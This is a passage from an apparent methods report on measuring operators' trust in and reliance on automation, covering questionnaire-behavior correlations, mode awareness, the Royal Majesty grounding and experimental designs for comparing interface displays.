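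Many jobs contain both kinds of decision. In the earthquake example, the evaluator can still score whether operators noticed a wrong fuel estimate or rejected a route into a hillside. For the choice between delivering and searching, the evaluator could ask experienced operators to judge whether the person considered the main alternatives and sought the relevant information. Benk and Sokol favor judging the process in this way, but they admit that it goes against people's strong tendency to judge decisions by their outcomes. For example, few people would call the hiker's decision a success, however carefully the hiker made it.

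## Whether trust scores predict what operators do

Operators can complete a trust questionnaire in a minute or two, but scoring their decisions requires a benchmark, a simulator and many test cases. Evaluators could skip most of that work if operators with higher trust scores consistently relied more on the system. Many trust researchers assume they do. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that researchers often discuss trust and dependence (another word for reliance) as if they were perfectly correlated, and lists several studies that ignore the difference.

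### The correlation across people

Patton searched the human factors literature for experiments that measured trust with a questionnaire and also recorded what people did, such as switching automation on or agreeing with its advice. Across a review of 14 articles, the correlations between trust and dependence ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15. (The dissertation's discussion gives 0.13, a difference too small to matter.)

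Squaring 0.15 gives about 0.02, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in dependence. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55 percent of the more trusting half of operators would also be in the more reliant half, compared with 50 percent if trust and dependence were unrelated.

The extreme results deserve little weight. The correlation of 0.71 comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six people, and the same paper reports a correlation of −0.16, also from six people. Chien and colleagues tested the largest sample, 360 people, and found correlations of 0.30 with a less automated aid and 0.09 with a more automated one. Patton also warns that one paper reported a significant correlation but omitted the figure for a nonsignificant one, which may have raised the average slightly.

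Measurement error weakens correlations too, but probably not enough to explain such a low average. The usual correction is

r<sub>true</sub> = r<sub>observed</sub> / √(ab)

where *a* and *b* are the shares of the variation in each measure that are not noise. If these were 0.9 for the trust questionnaire and 0.6 for a short record of decisions, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of about 0.20.

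Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average correlation and concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the system's reliability, they found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. If an improved planner raised trust by 20 percent of the scale's range, for example, operators might accept only 10 percentage points more of its routes. The ratio depends on how one puts ratings and behavior on a common scale, but an evaluator who forecast reliance from trust would tend to expect too large a change.

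### Trust and automation use among 17 aviators

Ranes and colleagues tested the assumption in a US Army study of experienced aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four five-minute trials in a simulator, monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources at the same time. They could switch on automation for any of the four tasks themselves, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped below a threshold. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

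Before the trials, the aviators completed a six-item questionnaire on their propensity to trust automation, and after each trial they completed the Jian scale. Those with a higher propensity to trust automation scored higher on the Jian scale. But neither measure predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted prompts.

The type of task was a much better predictor. Aviators switched on the automation without a prompt in 59 of 68 cases for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. Workload predicted whether they accepted prompts. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not, although a task that was going badly could have increased both workload and acceptance.

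The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered even 70 percent reliability good enough. Five minutes may also have been too short for them to notice the difference.

With 17 people, a true correlation of zero would produce sample correlations between about −0.48 and 0.48 in 95 percent of studies. The result is therefore compatible with no relationship or with a moderate one. If the true correlation were 0.15, a simple test on 17 people would detect it about 9 percent of the time, and an evaluator would need about 350 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

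Each aviator gave one Jian trust rating per trial for the automation of all four tasks together, so the rating could not explain why the aviator automated resource management but not communications. To predict such choices, an evaluator would at least have to ask about trust in each task's automation separately.

### Similar trust, opposite behavior

A drone experiment shows that even a change in trust may be a poor predictor of how behavior will change. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (February 2026) asked 68 people to monitor drones with help from a collision avoidance aid. Some versions tended to miss collisions, and others to give false alarms. The researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable.

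Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid was prone to misses or to false alarms. But participants acted on alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and when it gave no alert, they carried on as normal more often if it was prone to false alarms.

Both responses make sense. Take 100 flights, 20 of them with an obstacle in the way, and two aids that each make ten errors:

| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
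|---|---|---|
| Obstacles detected | 20 | 10 |
| Obstacles missed | 0 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 0 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 67% | 100% |
| Share of silences that are right | 100% | 89% |

Both aids are right on 90 percent of flights. An operator could reasonably give them the same trust score, but check the first aid's alerts and keep looking for obstacles when the second is silent. Evaluators of warning systems should therefore record responses to alerts and silences separately, and could ask about trust in each.

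### Evidence that trust does predict reliance

Trust scores predict people's stated intentions much better than they predict logged behavior. In the S-TIAS experiments, for instance, the scores were closely related to people's intention to use a system. Some studies also link trust to decisions.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve a budget experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. Participants then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. More than half of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. The more participants trusted the assistant's competence, the more likely they were to reject the budget in the end (standardized coefficient 0.209). Emotional trust had no significant effect.

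This is better evidence than a stated intention, but participants rated their trust after the second decision, so some may have rated the assistant highly because they had just followed it. The choice was also hypothetical and had no consequences for them. Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more, so trust and reliance did not always go together even in this study.

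Asking about trust before the decision avoids one of these problems. In an experiment described in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people rated their trust after each problem so the researchers could test whether the rating predicted acceptance of the AI's advice on the next problem. The rating should be about the particular system, because earlier studies cited in the paper found that people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance.

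Driving research gives stronger evidence that trust scores are linked to what operators do. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people drive a simulated automated car in good weather, then in heavy rain with slight swerves and a threat to withhold half their pay if they drove badly. The researchers asked the drivers eight times per drive how much they trusted the system.

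| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at a video instead of the driving | 42% | 27% |

The same people trusted and relied on the car less when the risk rose. Everyone drove the low-risk route first, so practice could have affected the comparison, though Ebinger and colleagues argue that practice would normally have increased trust and reliance. Their results do not establish that lower trust caused the takeovers, because rain and swerving could have lowered trust and, separately, made drivers want to steer.

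### Differences between people and changes within a person

The driving results are compatible with the low correlation in Patton's review because Ebinger and colleagues compared the same people under two conditions, while Patton's average measures whether people who trust automation more than others also depend on it more.

Three hypothetical drone operators show how the answers can differ. The table gives their trust in the planner, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the share of its routes they accept.

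| | Trust in calm air | Routes accepted in calm air | Trust in gusts | Routes accepted in gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 6 | 70% | 4 | 50% |
| Operator 2 | 5 | 90% | 3 | 70% |
| Operator 3 | 4 | 70% | 2 | 50% |

Across the three operators, the correlation between trust and the share of routes accepted is zero in either kind of weather. But in gusts, each operator's trust falls by 2 points and their acceptance rate falls by 20 percentage points. An evaluator could not use the scores to identify which operator relies on the planner most, but a drop in one operator's score would be a sign that this operator was about to rely on it less.

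Combining groups can reverse a correlation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people with higher trust followed the AI's advice more often overall, with a correlation of 0.425. But within each of three groups, which received different explanations or none, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This can happen when groups with higher average trust follow the advice more often, but the more trusting people within each group follow it less often. An evaluator who tests several displays should therefore calculate the correlation both within each display and overall.

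Trust and reliance also do not always change together between conditions. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) analyzed the results of 80 people who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. Participants answered, saw the advice of an automated aid and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for half the participants and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the rest. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

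Trust did not change measurably in either group. Dependence, the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the aid's answer, tended to rise in one group and fall in the other as the aid became more reliable. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

Participants could have produced this pattern without changing how much they trusted the aid or how they treated its advice. For example, a participant might be right 70 percent of the time alone. When the aid disagrees, they might switch to its answer 50 percent of the time if it is right but only 20 percent if it is wrong, because wrong advice fits the image less well. With a perfect aid, this participant switches in 50 percent of disagreements. With an aid that is right half the time, most disagreements involve wrong advice, so the switch rate falls to 29 percent.

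Feedback may also matter. Holland and colleagues suspect that their participants could not tell how well they were doing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied whether people received feedback. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation with an AI assistant, they followed a consistently accurate assistant 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent. Evaluators should therefore give operators the same feedback in a test as they receive at work, since richer feedback could make operators' reliance look better matched to the system's accuracy than it will be in practice.

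### Confidence in one's own skill

Operators choose between relying on the system and doing the task themselves, so a measure of trust in the system covers only half of the comparison. Lee and Moray argued in 1994 that operators weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in doing the task by hand. A drone operator who rates trust in the route planner at 70 out of 100 and confidence in manual planning at 85 may reject the planner's routes. A novice may accept them with a trust rating of only 50 if their confidence in manual planning is 30.

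Patton tested this idea in three experiments. In a simulated warehouse, people used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. Making the task harder did not affect how much they used automation, but it did not affect their self-confidence either. In the other two experiments, people identified hostile ships, and their use of automation again depended on the difference between their trust and their self-confidence.

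But self-confidence cannot explain the whole gap. If reliance depended entirely on trust minus self-confidence, and the two varied equally and independently, trust alone would still correlate with reliance at 1/√2, or about 0.71. That is far above the average of 0.15, so other influences must matter a great deal.

Evaluators can measure self-confidence with a single question. Holland and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with "I am confident in my abilities to perform this task" on the same kind of slider they used for trust. Including the two ratings separately in a statistical model is safer than subtracting one from the other, because a 10-point difference in trust may not be equivalent to a 10-point difference in self-confidence.

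The order of the sessions can affect the answers. Patton cites an experiment by Moray and colleagues in which operators felt more confident if they had performed the task by hand before using the automation. Riley found in 1995 that people's self-confidence influenced their use of automation but did not accurately reflect their competence. An operator who rejects the planner's routes out of self-confidence may therefore be making a mistake unrelated to distrust.

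### Workload, rules and the lack of alternatives

Operators with a heavy workload may rely on a system they distrust because they have no time to check its advice. Patton cites several experiments in which people depended on automation more as their tasks became harder, although a few found the opposite. In one experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, people trusted the automation less as their workload rose, but spent less time watching it.

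*Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that difficult conditions can lower people's trust in automation while increasing their reliance on it. When a task gets harder, people may doubt their own ability and rely more on the automation. But the automation is likely to make more errors on harder cases, and people who notice those errors will trust it less. In gusty wind, for example, a drone operator could give the route planner a lower trust score but accept more of its routes.

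If an employer requires operators to accept every route unless they can document a fault, nearly all of them will do so, leaving almost no differences in behavior for trust scores to predict. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that a system's errors can affect people's dependence on it through trust only if people face a clear choice and depending on the system involves some risk. An evaluator should check both conditions before interpreting a low correlation between trust scores and behavior.

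People may also rely on a source because it is easy to reach. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help, partly because they feared looking incompetent. The students had doubts about AI tools but used them often. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is. A drone operator whose only alternative to the planner is an hour of manual work is in a similar position.

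### General ratings and particular decisions

A trust questionnaire usually measures trust in a whole system, but an operator decides about one route at a time. Details of a route, such as how close it passes to a power line, can easily outweigh the operator's general opinion of the system.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports that people with more general trust in AI were more willing to rely on the financial advice they saw, with a standardized coefficient of 0.227. The coefficient fell to 0.053 once the analysis included their trust in that advice and their ratings of it, such as how good it was and whether it acknowledged risk. General trust may still have affected reliance by making people see the advice more favorably, but it added little to the prediction once those measures were included.

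People's opinion of a whole system can also lead them to misjudge one of its components. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, had people monitor two drones at once. When one was unreliable, people trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. Trust and reliance fell together, but both were too low for the reliable drone. Asking about each drone separately would not have prevented the mistake, but it would have let the evaluator see it.

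Even a specific intention can fail to predict behavior. An operator may plan to check every route near a power line, then skip the check when two drones need attention at once. If trust affects reliance only through intentions, the correlation between trust and reliance is the product of the correlations at the two steps. For example, if trust correlates at 0.6 with intention and intention correlates at 0.5 with reliance, trust correlates at only 0.3 with reliance. Evaluators should therefore not present a result about intended use as evidence of what operators will do.

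### What a trust score is still good for

Trust scores can show differences between systems even if they do not predict which individuals will rely on a system most, because individual differences tend to average out in a group. In Gegoff and colleagues' uninhabited vehicle study, average trust was 3.14 with the more reliable advice and 2.30 with the less reliable advice, a difference of more than one standard deviation with either display. If operators' average trust fell that much after a software update, the evaluator would have good reason to look for new faults, even if the acceptance rate had not changed.

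Trust scores can also reveal problems that a log of decisions would miss. Patton points out that operators who must depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and watch it more closely, neglecting their other tasks. Two drone operators could accept the same routes from an automated planner, one calmly and the other while anxiously checking the terrain and neglecting the radio. The second might need better information about the planner or a lighter workload.

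Trust scores are most useful when the evaluator compares them with operators' decisions and the system's record. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use AI, recommends checking whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and whether people's actions suit the risk. If a route planner shows operators three bad routes and their trust stays at 6 out of 7, they may not have noticed the errors. If their trust falls to 3 but they accept as many routes as before, the evaluator should ask whether they had the time, authority and means to refuse.

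## Testing whether operators understand how the system decides and what state it is in

To judge when to rely on a system, operators need to know how it reaches its decisions, including what data it uses and what it ignores. Psychologists call a person's internal picture of how something works a mental model. Operators also need to know what state the system is in: which mode is active, what data are coming in, whether all its parts are working and what it will do next.

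To calibrate their trust, operators need to know both how the system decides and what state it is in. Suppose 95 percent of a planner's routes are sound when it has a live wind reading, but only 60 percent when the reading is out of date, which happens on one flight in ten. An operator who knows this but cannot tell whether the reading is live can at best expect the overall average of 91.5 percent, which is slightly too low for most flights and far too high for the rest. An operator who sees that the reading is three hours old but does not know that the planner depends on it has no reason to expect worse routes than usual.

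### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes how the crew kept trusting their navigation equipment long after it had stopped tracking the ship's true position.

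The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, under an autopilot that took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes later, according to a safety recommendation letter (NTSB, 1997), the receiver's antenna cable had separated enough that the receiver switched to dead reckoning. This method estimates a position from the last known one using only course and speed, so it did not account for the wind and sea pushing the ship west-southwest. The ship sailed on dead reckoning for more than 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours that Lee and See give.

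The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second and with the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. It could also have triggered an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. All the watch officers testified that they knew what the letters meant and had seen them before, but not on this voyage.

As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 meters. Once the GPS receiver was dead reckoning too, both positions left out the same drift, so the alarm stayed silent. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to check for the mark. The silence may have reassured the officers, because on earlier voyages the alarm had usually sounded when the GPS signal failed for a few minutes.

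Several observations could have revealed the error. On the evening of June 10, the chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes because it appeared when and where the GPS position led him to expect it. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the intended track. The next officer on watch told the captain he had seen the second buoy when he had not, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights that are not normally visible from the traffic lanes, and then blue and white water ahead, this officer did nothing. The captain checked the ship's progress on a radar map, but the map used the same GPS position. A depth alarm might have warned the crew, but it was at its harbor setting of zero instead of the usual 3 meters.

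The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training, deficient equipment and procedures, and the last watch officer's failure to act on warning signs. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that navigators might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

The officers knew what dead reckoning was and what the letters on the display meant, so they would probably have passed a written test on the receiver. Their scores on a trust questionnaire would probably have been the same on the second day as on the first, because they had noticed nothing that would lower their trust. To find out whether they knew the receiver's current mode, an evaluator would have had to ask them which mode it was in at that moment.

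### Mode awareness and automation surprise

A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same commands or data. Mode awareness is an operator's knowledge of which mode is active and how the system will behave in it. Sarter and Woods, who studied airline pilots, made mode awareness and "automation surprise" central to cockpit research. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues explain in *Avoiding automation surprise* that such a surprise leaves operators asking what the system is doing, why it did it and what it will do next.

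In an interview, one drone pilot said modes that hold an aircraft's speed or height can appear to do the opposite of what the pilot asked, and "the urge is to take control until you realize what it's doing". For example, a drone in a mode that holds its airspeed may lower its nose when the pilot commands a climb, because it is flying too slowly to climb safely. A pilot who does not know this mode is active may take over from automation that is working correctly.

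Operators can also lose mode awareness without being surprised, so an evaluator who counts only surprises will overlook some of the most dangerous lapses. The Royal Majesty's officers were wrong about the receiver's mode for a day and a half, and were first surprised when the ship veered off course minutes before it grounded. Mode changes that a system makes by itself are especially easy to miss, because the operator has done nothing that would prompt a check.

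### Three levels of transparency

Designers can help operators by making an interface more transparent. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014, sorts the information an interface might show into three levels. The first two columns below give Gegoff and colleagues' summary of the levels, and the third gives a drone display for each.

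| Level | What the interface shows | Example for the drone operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goals, intentions and proposed actions | A map with the new route over the ridge and the label "Avoid valley gusts, deliver by 14:30" |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the proposal | A panel with the gusts in the valley (16 meters per second), the planner's limit (12) and the extra fuel that the ridge route needs |
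| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | A gauge with the fuel expected on arrival (18 percent) and its likely range (9 to 25 percent) |

The boundaries between levels can be unclear. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, both displays showed which of two vehicles the program rated better on each capability, along with its final scores. The fuller display, which the researchers treated as roughly equivalent to all three levels, also showed which hazards the program had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Those additions concern the program's reasoning as much as its projections. Readers therefore can't tell what operators saw if an evaluator reports only that a display "reached Level 3".

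An interface can cover all three levels for a route without showing the condition of the data behind it. If the drone's position data is an hour old, the planner bases the route, the reasons and the fuel forecast on the wrong location. A detailed explanation might then make a bad route more convincing.

### Three tests of actual understanding

The most direct way to find out whether operators know a system's state is to pause the task and ask them. In the best-known version, Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at moments operators cannot predict, hides the displays and asks a few questions before resuming. For the drone, the experimenter might ask which mode the planner is in, how old its wind reading is and which waypoint comes next. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's log.

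The pauses have to include abnormal states. If the wind reading is live at 16 of 20 pauses and lost at the other four, an operator who always answers "live" is right 80 percent of the time without noticing any of the failures. The evaluator should therefore report how many of the four losses the operator identified and, separately, how often the operator reported a loss that had not happened. The evaluator should also mix in questions about other subjects, because operators who expect to be asked about the wind reading will check it more than they would at work.

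Asking operators during the task also avoids relying on their memory. The Royal Majesty's chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with a second navigation system twice in the hours before the grounding, and that the two positions were about a mile apart both times. His testimony is hard to reconcile with a GPS error that had been growing for more than a day and reached about 17 miles that night.

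A second test is to show operators a situation and ask what the system will do next. Some operators already have to make such predictions at work. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied British rail signalers, who direct trains with the help of Automated Route Setting. The system does not show which route it will set, so signalers use their experience to decide when to step in. To test signalers, an evaluator could pause a simulation as two late trains approach a junction and ask which one the system will send first.

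Asking operators to predict what the system will do mainly tests their mental model of how it decides, although the right answer also depends on the system's state. Some of the test situations should be unlike those in training, so that operators cannot answer from memory.

The third test is to ask operators to find the error in a recommendation. Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' study had to choose which vehicle to send and say whether the program's information was accurate. The program could overlook a hazard on a vehicle's path or miscalculate its effect, for example by adding 10 minutes to a journey instead of 14. When the recommended vehicle was the right one despite an error, participants had to accept the recommendation and report that the information was inaccurate. Someone who chose the right vehicle without checking the calculation would get those missions wrong.

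In this method, rejecting the recommended vehicle also automatically reported an error, so a correct rejection did not prove that the participant had found the mistake. An evaluator can check this by asking operators to point to the wrong figure. Operators who can't find it may not have looked at the relevant part of the display, or may have looked without understanding it. Gegoff and colleagues suggest distinguishing these cases by tracking participants' eye movements or by covering information until participants choose to uncover it.

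### When operators only feel that they understand

Questionnaires cannot replace these tests, because neither the STS process items nor TOAST's understanding items check operators' beliefs against how the system works.

Suppose an operator averages 6.3 out of 7 on TOAST's understanding items and 6 out of 7 on the STS process items. The evaluator shows the operator 40 situations, each with two possible routes, and asks which route the planner will choose. The operator is right 22 times, or 55 percent. Someone guessing would usually be right 14 to 26 times, so this score is no evidence that the operator can predict the planner.

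The evaluator can learn more from the individual answers. In half of the situations, the planner had live wind data and chose a sheltered route. In the other half, it had lost the data, which a small icon on the display indicated, and chose a shorter route over a ridge. The evaluator then repeats the test with 40 new situations of the same kinds, this time telling the operator whether the planner has wind data.

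| Planner's state | Right answers, operator not told the state | Right answers, operator told the state |
|---|---|---|
| Live wind data | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Wind data lost | 4 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| All situations | 22 of 40 (55%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |

In the first test, the operator nearly always predicted what the planner does with live data, whichever state it was in. Guessing would have given about ten correct predictions in each state, so the operator was not guessing. The second test shows that the operator also knows what the planner does without wind data, so they probably missed the icon in the first test. A more visible icon should help. If the score had stayed at 4 out of 20 in the second test, the operator would instead have needed training in how the planner works without wind data.

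Schuff and colleagues' experiment with explanations found a real case of this gap between felt and actual understanding. Operators' ratings of their own understanding are still worth collecting alongside a test, because they show which operators are unaware of their mistakes. Operators who score low on the test may ask for help if they also rate their understanding as low, but have no reason to if they rate it as high.

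### How operators infer trustworthiness from cues

In 2025, *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* introduced the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which helps identify where an operator's assessment of a system goes wrong. The model assumes that people cannot observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as past errors, a published accuracy figure or the logo of a well-known company. Their assessment is likely to be accurate only if the cues are relevant and available, and if they notice the cues and use them correctly.

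Suppose the drone's wind sensor freezes, and the display goes on showing a breeze of 3 meters per second while the real wind rises to 15. The age of the reading is the cue that should reveal the fault. It can fail to do so in four ways:

| Condition | How it could fail | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The age resets whenever the sensor sends a signal, even if the signal repeats an old measurement | Calculate the age from the last new measurement |
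| Availability | The display does not show the age | Add it to the display |
| Detection | The age appears in small gray type, and the operator does not notice it | Make it more prominent or add a sound |
| Use | The operator sees that the reading is 40 minutes old but does not know that the planner depends on it | Explain this in training or in a warning on the display |

Tests of understanding help to separate these cases. To test whether operators have noticed the cue, evaluators can pause the task and ask how old the reading is. They can also tell operators the reading's age and ask them to predict the planner's next route, which tests whether they can use the cue.

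On the Royal Majesty, the letters "DR" were relevant and available, and the officers knew how to interpret them but did not notice them. They did look often at the radar map, but it was no longer a relevant cue to the ship's position once the receiver was wrong. The paper describing the model notes that cues can lose their relevance, and suggests that some, such as performance figures, could carry an expiration date.

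Cues can also come from other people. The captain looked at the map and asked the officers about the buoys, and their answers seemed to confirm the ship's position. But both officers had relied on the GPS, so all three pieces of evidence depended on the same faulty receiver. Evaluators testing a team should check whether its members can tell when their sources are independent.

The model also distinguishes accurate assessments from justified ones. If the drone's display never showed the age of the wind reading, an operator who trusted the planner was wrong but had made a reasonable inference from the available cues. Blaming the operator for poor calibration would be a mistake, and more training would not supply the missing information.

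The model is a theory, and it does not specify how people weigh and combine cues. It also defines trustworthiness relative to each person's standards. A system that is right 85 percent of the time may be good enough for a novice who does worse alone, but not for an expert who does better. An evaluator therefore has to set a standard, such as the cost-based threshold for accepting advice, before calling anyone's assessment inaccurate.

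### Observing and interviewing working operators

Balfe and colleagues' study of signalers is one of the few that relate how well operators feel they understand a system to what they do at work. They observed 21 signalers, each with at least five years' experience of the route-setting system, in four control centers. They recorded what each signaler was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes, then gave them a questionnaire on trust and related beliefs. They compared the signalers who had intervened most with those who had intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation.

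Signalers who intervened less agreed more strongly with "I understand how ARS [the route-setting system] works" and "I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does" than those who intervened more. They also reported more trust in the system, but the two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ measurably. Signalers overall were more confident that they understood what the system did than why it made its decisions.

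The comparison involved only eight signalers who intervened rarely and five who intervened often. If the researchers compared all 19 statements for each of three activities (monitoring, intervening and time away from signaling tasks), they ran 57 tests, of which about three would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, seven of them for intervening, so chance probably does not explain the whole pattern. But 90 minutes of observation may be too short to measure a person's habits. One signaler, observed twice at the same workstation when trains were running smoothly, intervened much more on one occasion than on the other.

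Better understanding may lead signalers to intervene less, but those who seldom intervene may also come to feel that they understand the system. The researchers did not test actual understanding, so the signalers who felt most confident in theirs may not have been the best at predicting the system. They also counted every intervention as disuse without judging whether it was necessary, even though a signaler who steps in just before the system makes a mistake is doing the job well. A stronger study would test whether signalers can predict what the system will do and ask experts to judge whether each intervention was needed.

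Interviews show in more detail what operators want to know. In *Trustworthy UAV relationships* (2022), Parnell, Fischer and colleagues interviewed six drone operators and sorted their remarks by topic. When discussing trust in a single drone, the operators most often mentioned their past experience (23 times), the drone's current status (17) and their knowledge of how it works (15). One recalled a display that showed a steady speed of 15 meters per second when the aircraft should have been flying much faster. Another said the team would be more likely to bring a drone down manually if they did not know why it had suddenly turned around.

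These counts are only a rough guide to what matters. The interviewers had asked about past experience, which probably raised its count. Two other researchers sorted a sample of the remarks and agreed with the original sorting only about 40 percent of the time at first, and 65 to 72 percent after discussion.

Grindley and colleagues studied what pilots need in order to intervene. Nine pilots, five of them in the Royal Air Force, each described one occasion when they had intervened in automated flight and one when the system had initiated the intervention. The pilots talked most about what their displays showed (215 references) and the status of the aircraft (197). Their remarks about reduced trust were most often about not knowing enough about how the automation works (17) or what the aircraft was doing (16). One pilot said they would not have trusted the aircraft at the time "because I don't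 know what it's doing".

Based on these accounts, Grindley and colleagues recommend that displays show trends as well as current values, so that pilots can spot a slow decline before it triggers a warning. Displays should also flag old or incorrect data, and show safe limits so that pilots do not have to remember them. Remote pilots cannot hear the engine or feel the aircraft move, so designers should consider conveying some information through sound or touch. Pilots should also practice handling failures that develop gradually.

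Interviews can establish what information operators say they use or lack, but not whether a new display would improve their understanding. They also can't reveal problems that operators never noticed. An hour before the grounding, the Royal Majesty's officers could not have told an interviewer that they had missed the letters on the receiver. Grindley and colleagues also asked only about events that did not end badly. Interviews are most useful to an evaluator as a source of test questions. Based on the story of the steady speed reading, for example, an evaluator could freeze the speed display in a simulator, pause the task a minute later and ask operators how fast the drone is flying.

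## Comparing interface designs

Suppose designers address the problem of old wind readings by showing the reading's age in large type on the route planner's display. Operators may prefer the new display, but the evaluator needs an experiment to find out whether they accept fewer bad routes with it and whether their trust follows the planner's capability more closely.

### Designing the comparison

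The evaluator starts by stating which wrong decisions the new display should prevent, specifically enough to determine which cases to test. For example, the goal could be that operators stop accepting bad routes that the planner calculated from an old wind reading. A goal such as "operators should trust the planner appropriately" is too vague to test.

The cases should include right and wrong advice, both when the new display gives a warning and when it does not:

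| Planner's route | Wind reading | Right decision | Prediction for the new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, because the wind has changed | Old | Reject | Operators reject many more of these routes |
| Sound, because the wind has stayed the same | Old | Accept | Acceptance falls by no more than 5 percentage points |
| Sound | Live | Accept | Acceptance does not fall |
| Bad, because the map lacks a power line | Live | Reject | Rejections do not fall |

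Routes like the one with the missing power line matter because an operator who sees a live wind reading may feel reassured about the whole route and stop looking for other faults. Evaluators can easily forget these routes, since the new display has nothing to do with power lines. Sound routes with an old reading help reveal the opposite problem, since some operators may reject every route with a warning.

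The evaluator should write down the predictions, the main outcome and the planned analysis before collecting data. Someone who compares two equally good displays on seven unrelated measures has about a 30 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference, and could then present that measure as the main outcome.

Each display also needs testing with at least two levels of system reliability, such as a planner that is right 90 percent of the time and one that is right 65 percent of the time. The cases should otherwise match as closely as possible. In Gegoff and colleagues' study of uninhabited vehicles, 90 of the 120 missions were identical at both levels of reliability, and another 20 differed only in whether the program's information and recommendation were right. The researchers also matched each participant with one from each of the other groups, and the matched participants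 completed the missions in the same order.

Giving the two displays to separate groups of operators is usually safer. An operator who learns from the new display that the planner does badly with outdated wind data will still know this when they go back to the old display, which will then seem better than it is. Letting everyone use both displays requires fewer people, but the evaluator then has to vary the order and check whether it affected the results.

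During the test, the evaluator records each operator's decision on every route. The evaluator can give the trust questionnaire at the end, because asking about trust after each route might prompt operators to check the planner more carefully than they would at work.

### Why one level of reliability is not enough

A display can raise trust by helping operators recognize a reliable system, or by persuading them that a system is reliable whether or not it is. If the evaluator tests only one level of reliability, both kinds of display can produce the same scores.

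In this invented example, four groups of operators complete the STS performance items after using the planner. The last column adds a hypothetical rival display that is merely persuasive.

| Average STS performance score | Old display | New display | Persuasive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner right 90% of the time | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Planner right 65% of the time | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Gap between the two planners | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
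| Average of the two scores | 4.75 | 4.45 | 5.05 |

The new display raised operators' trust score for the better planner from 4.9 to 5.2 and lowered it for the worse planner from 4.6 to 3.7. Average trust fell, but the ratings followed the planners' capability more closely. An evaluator would see this only by testing both planners. With the better planner alone, the new display would score the same as the persuasive one, which also raised trust from 4.9 to 5.2. With the worse planner alone, the drop might simply mean that operators found the new display confusing or unpleasant.

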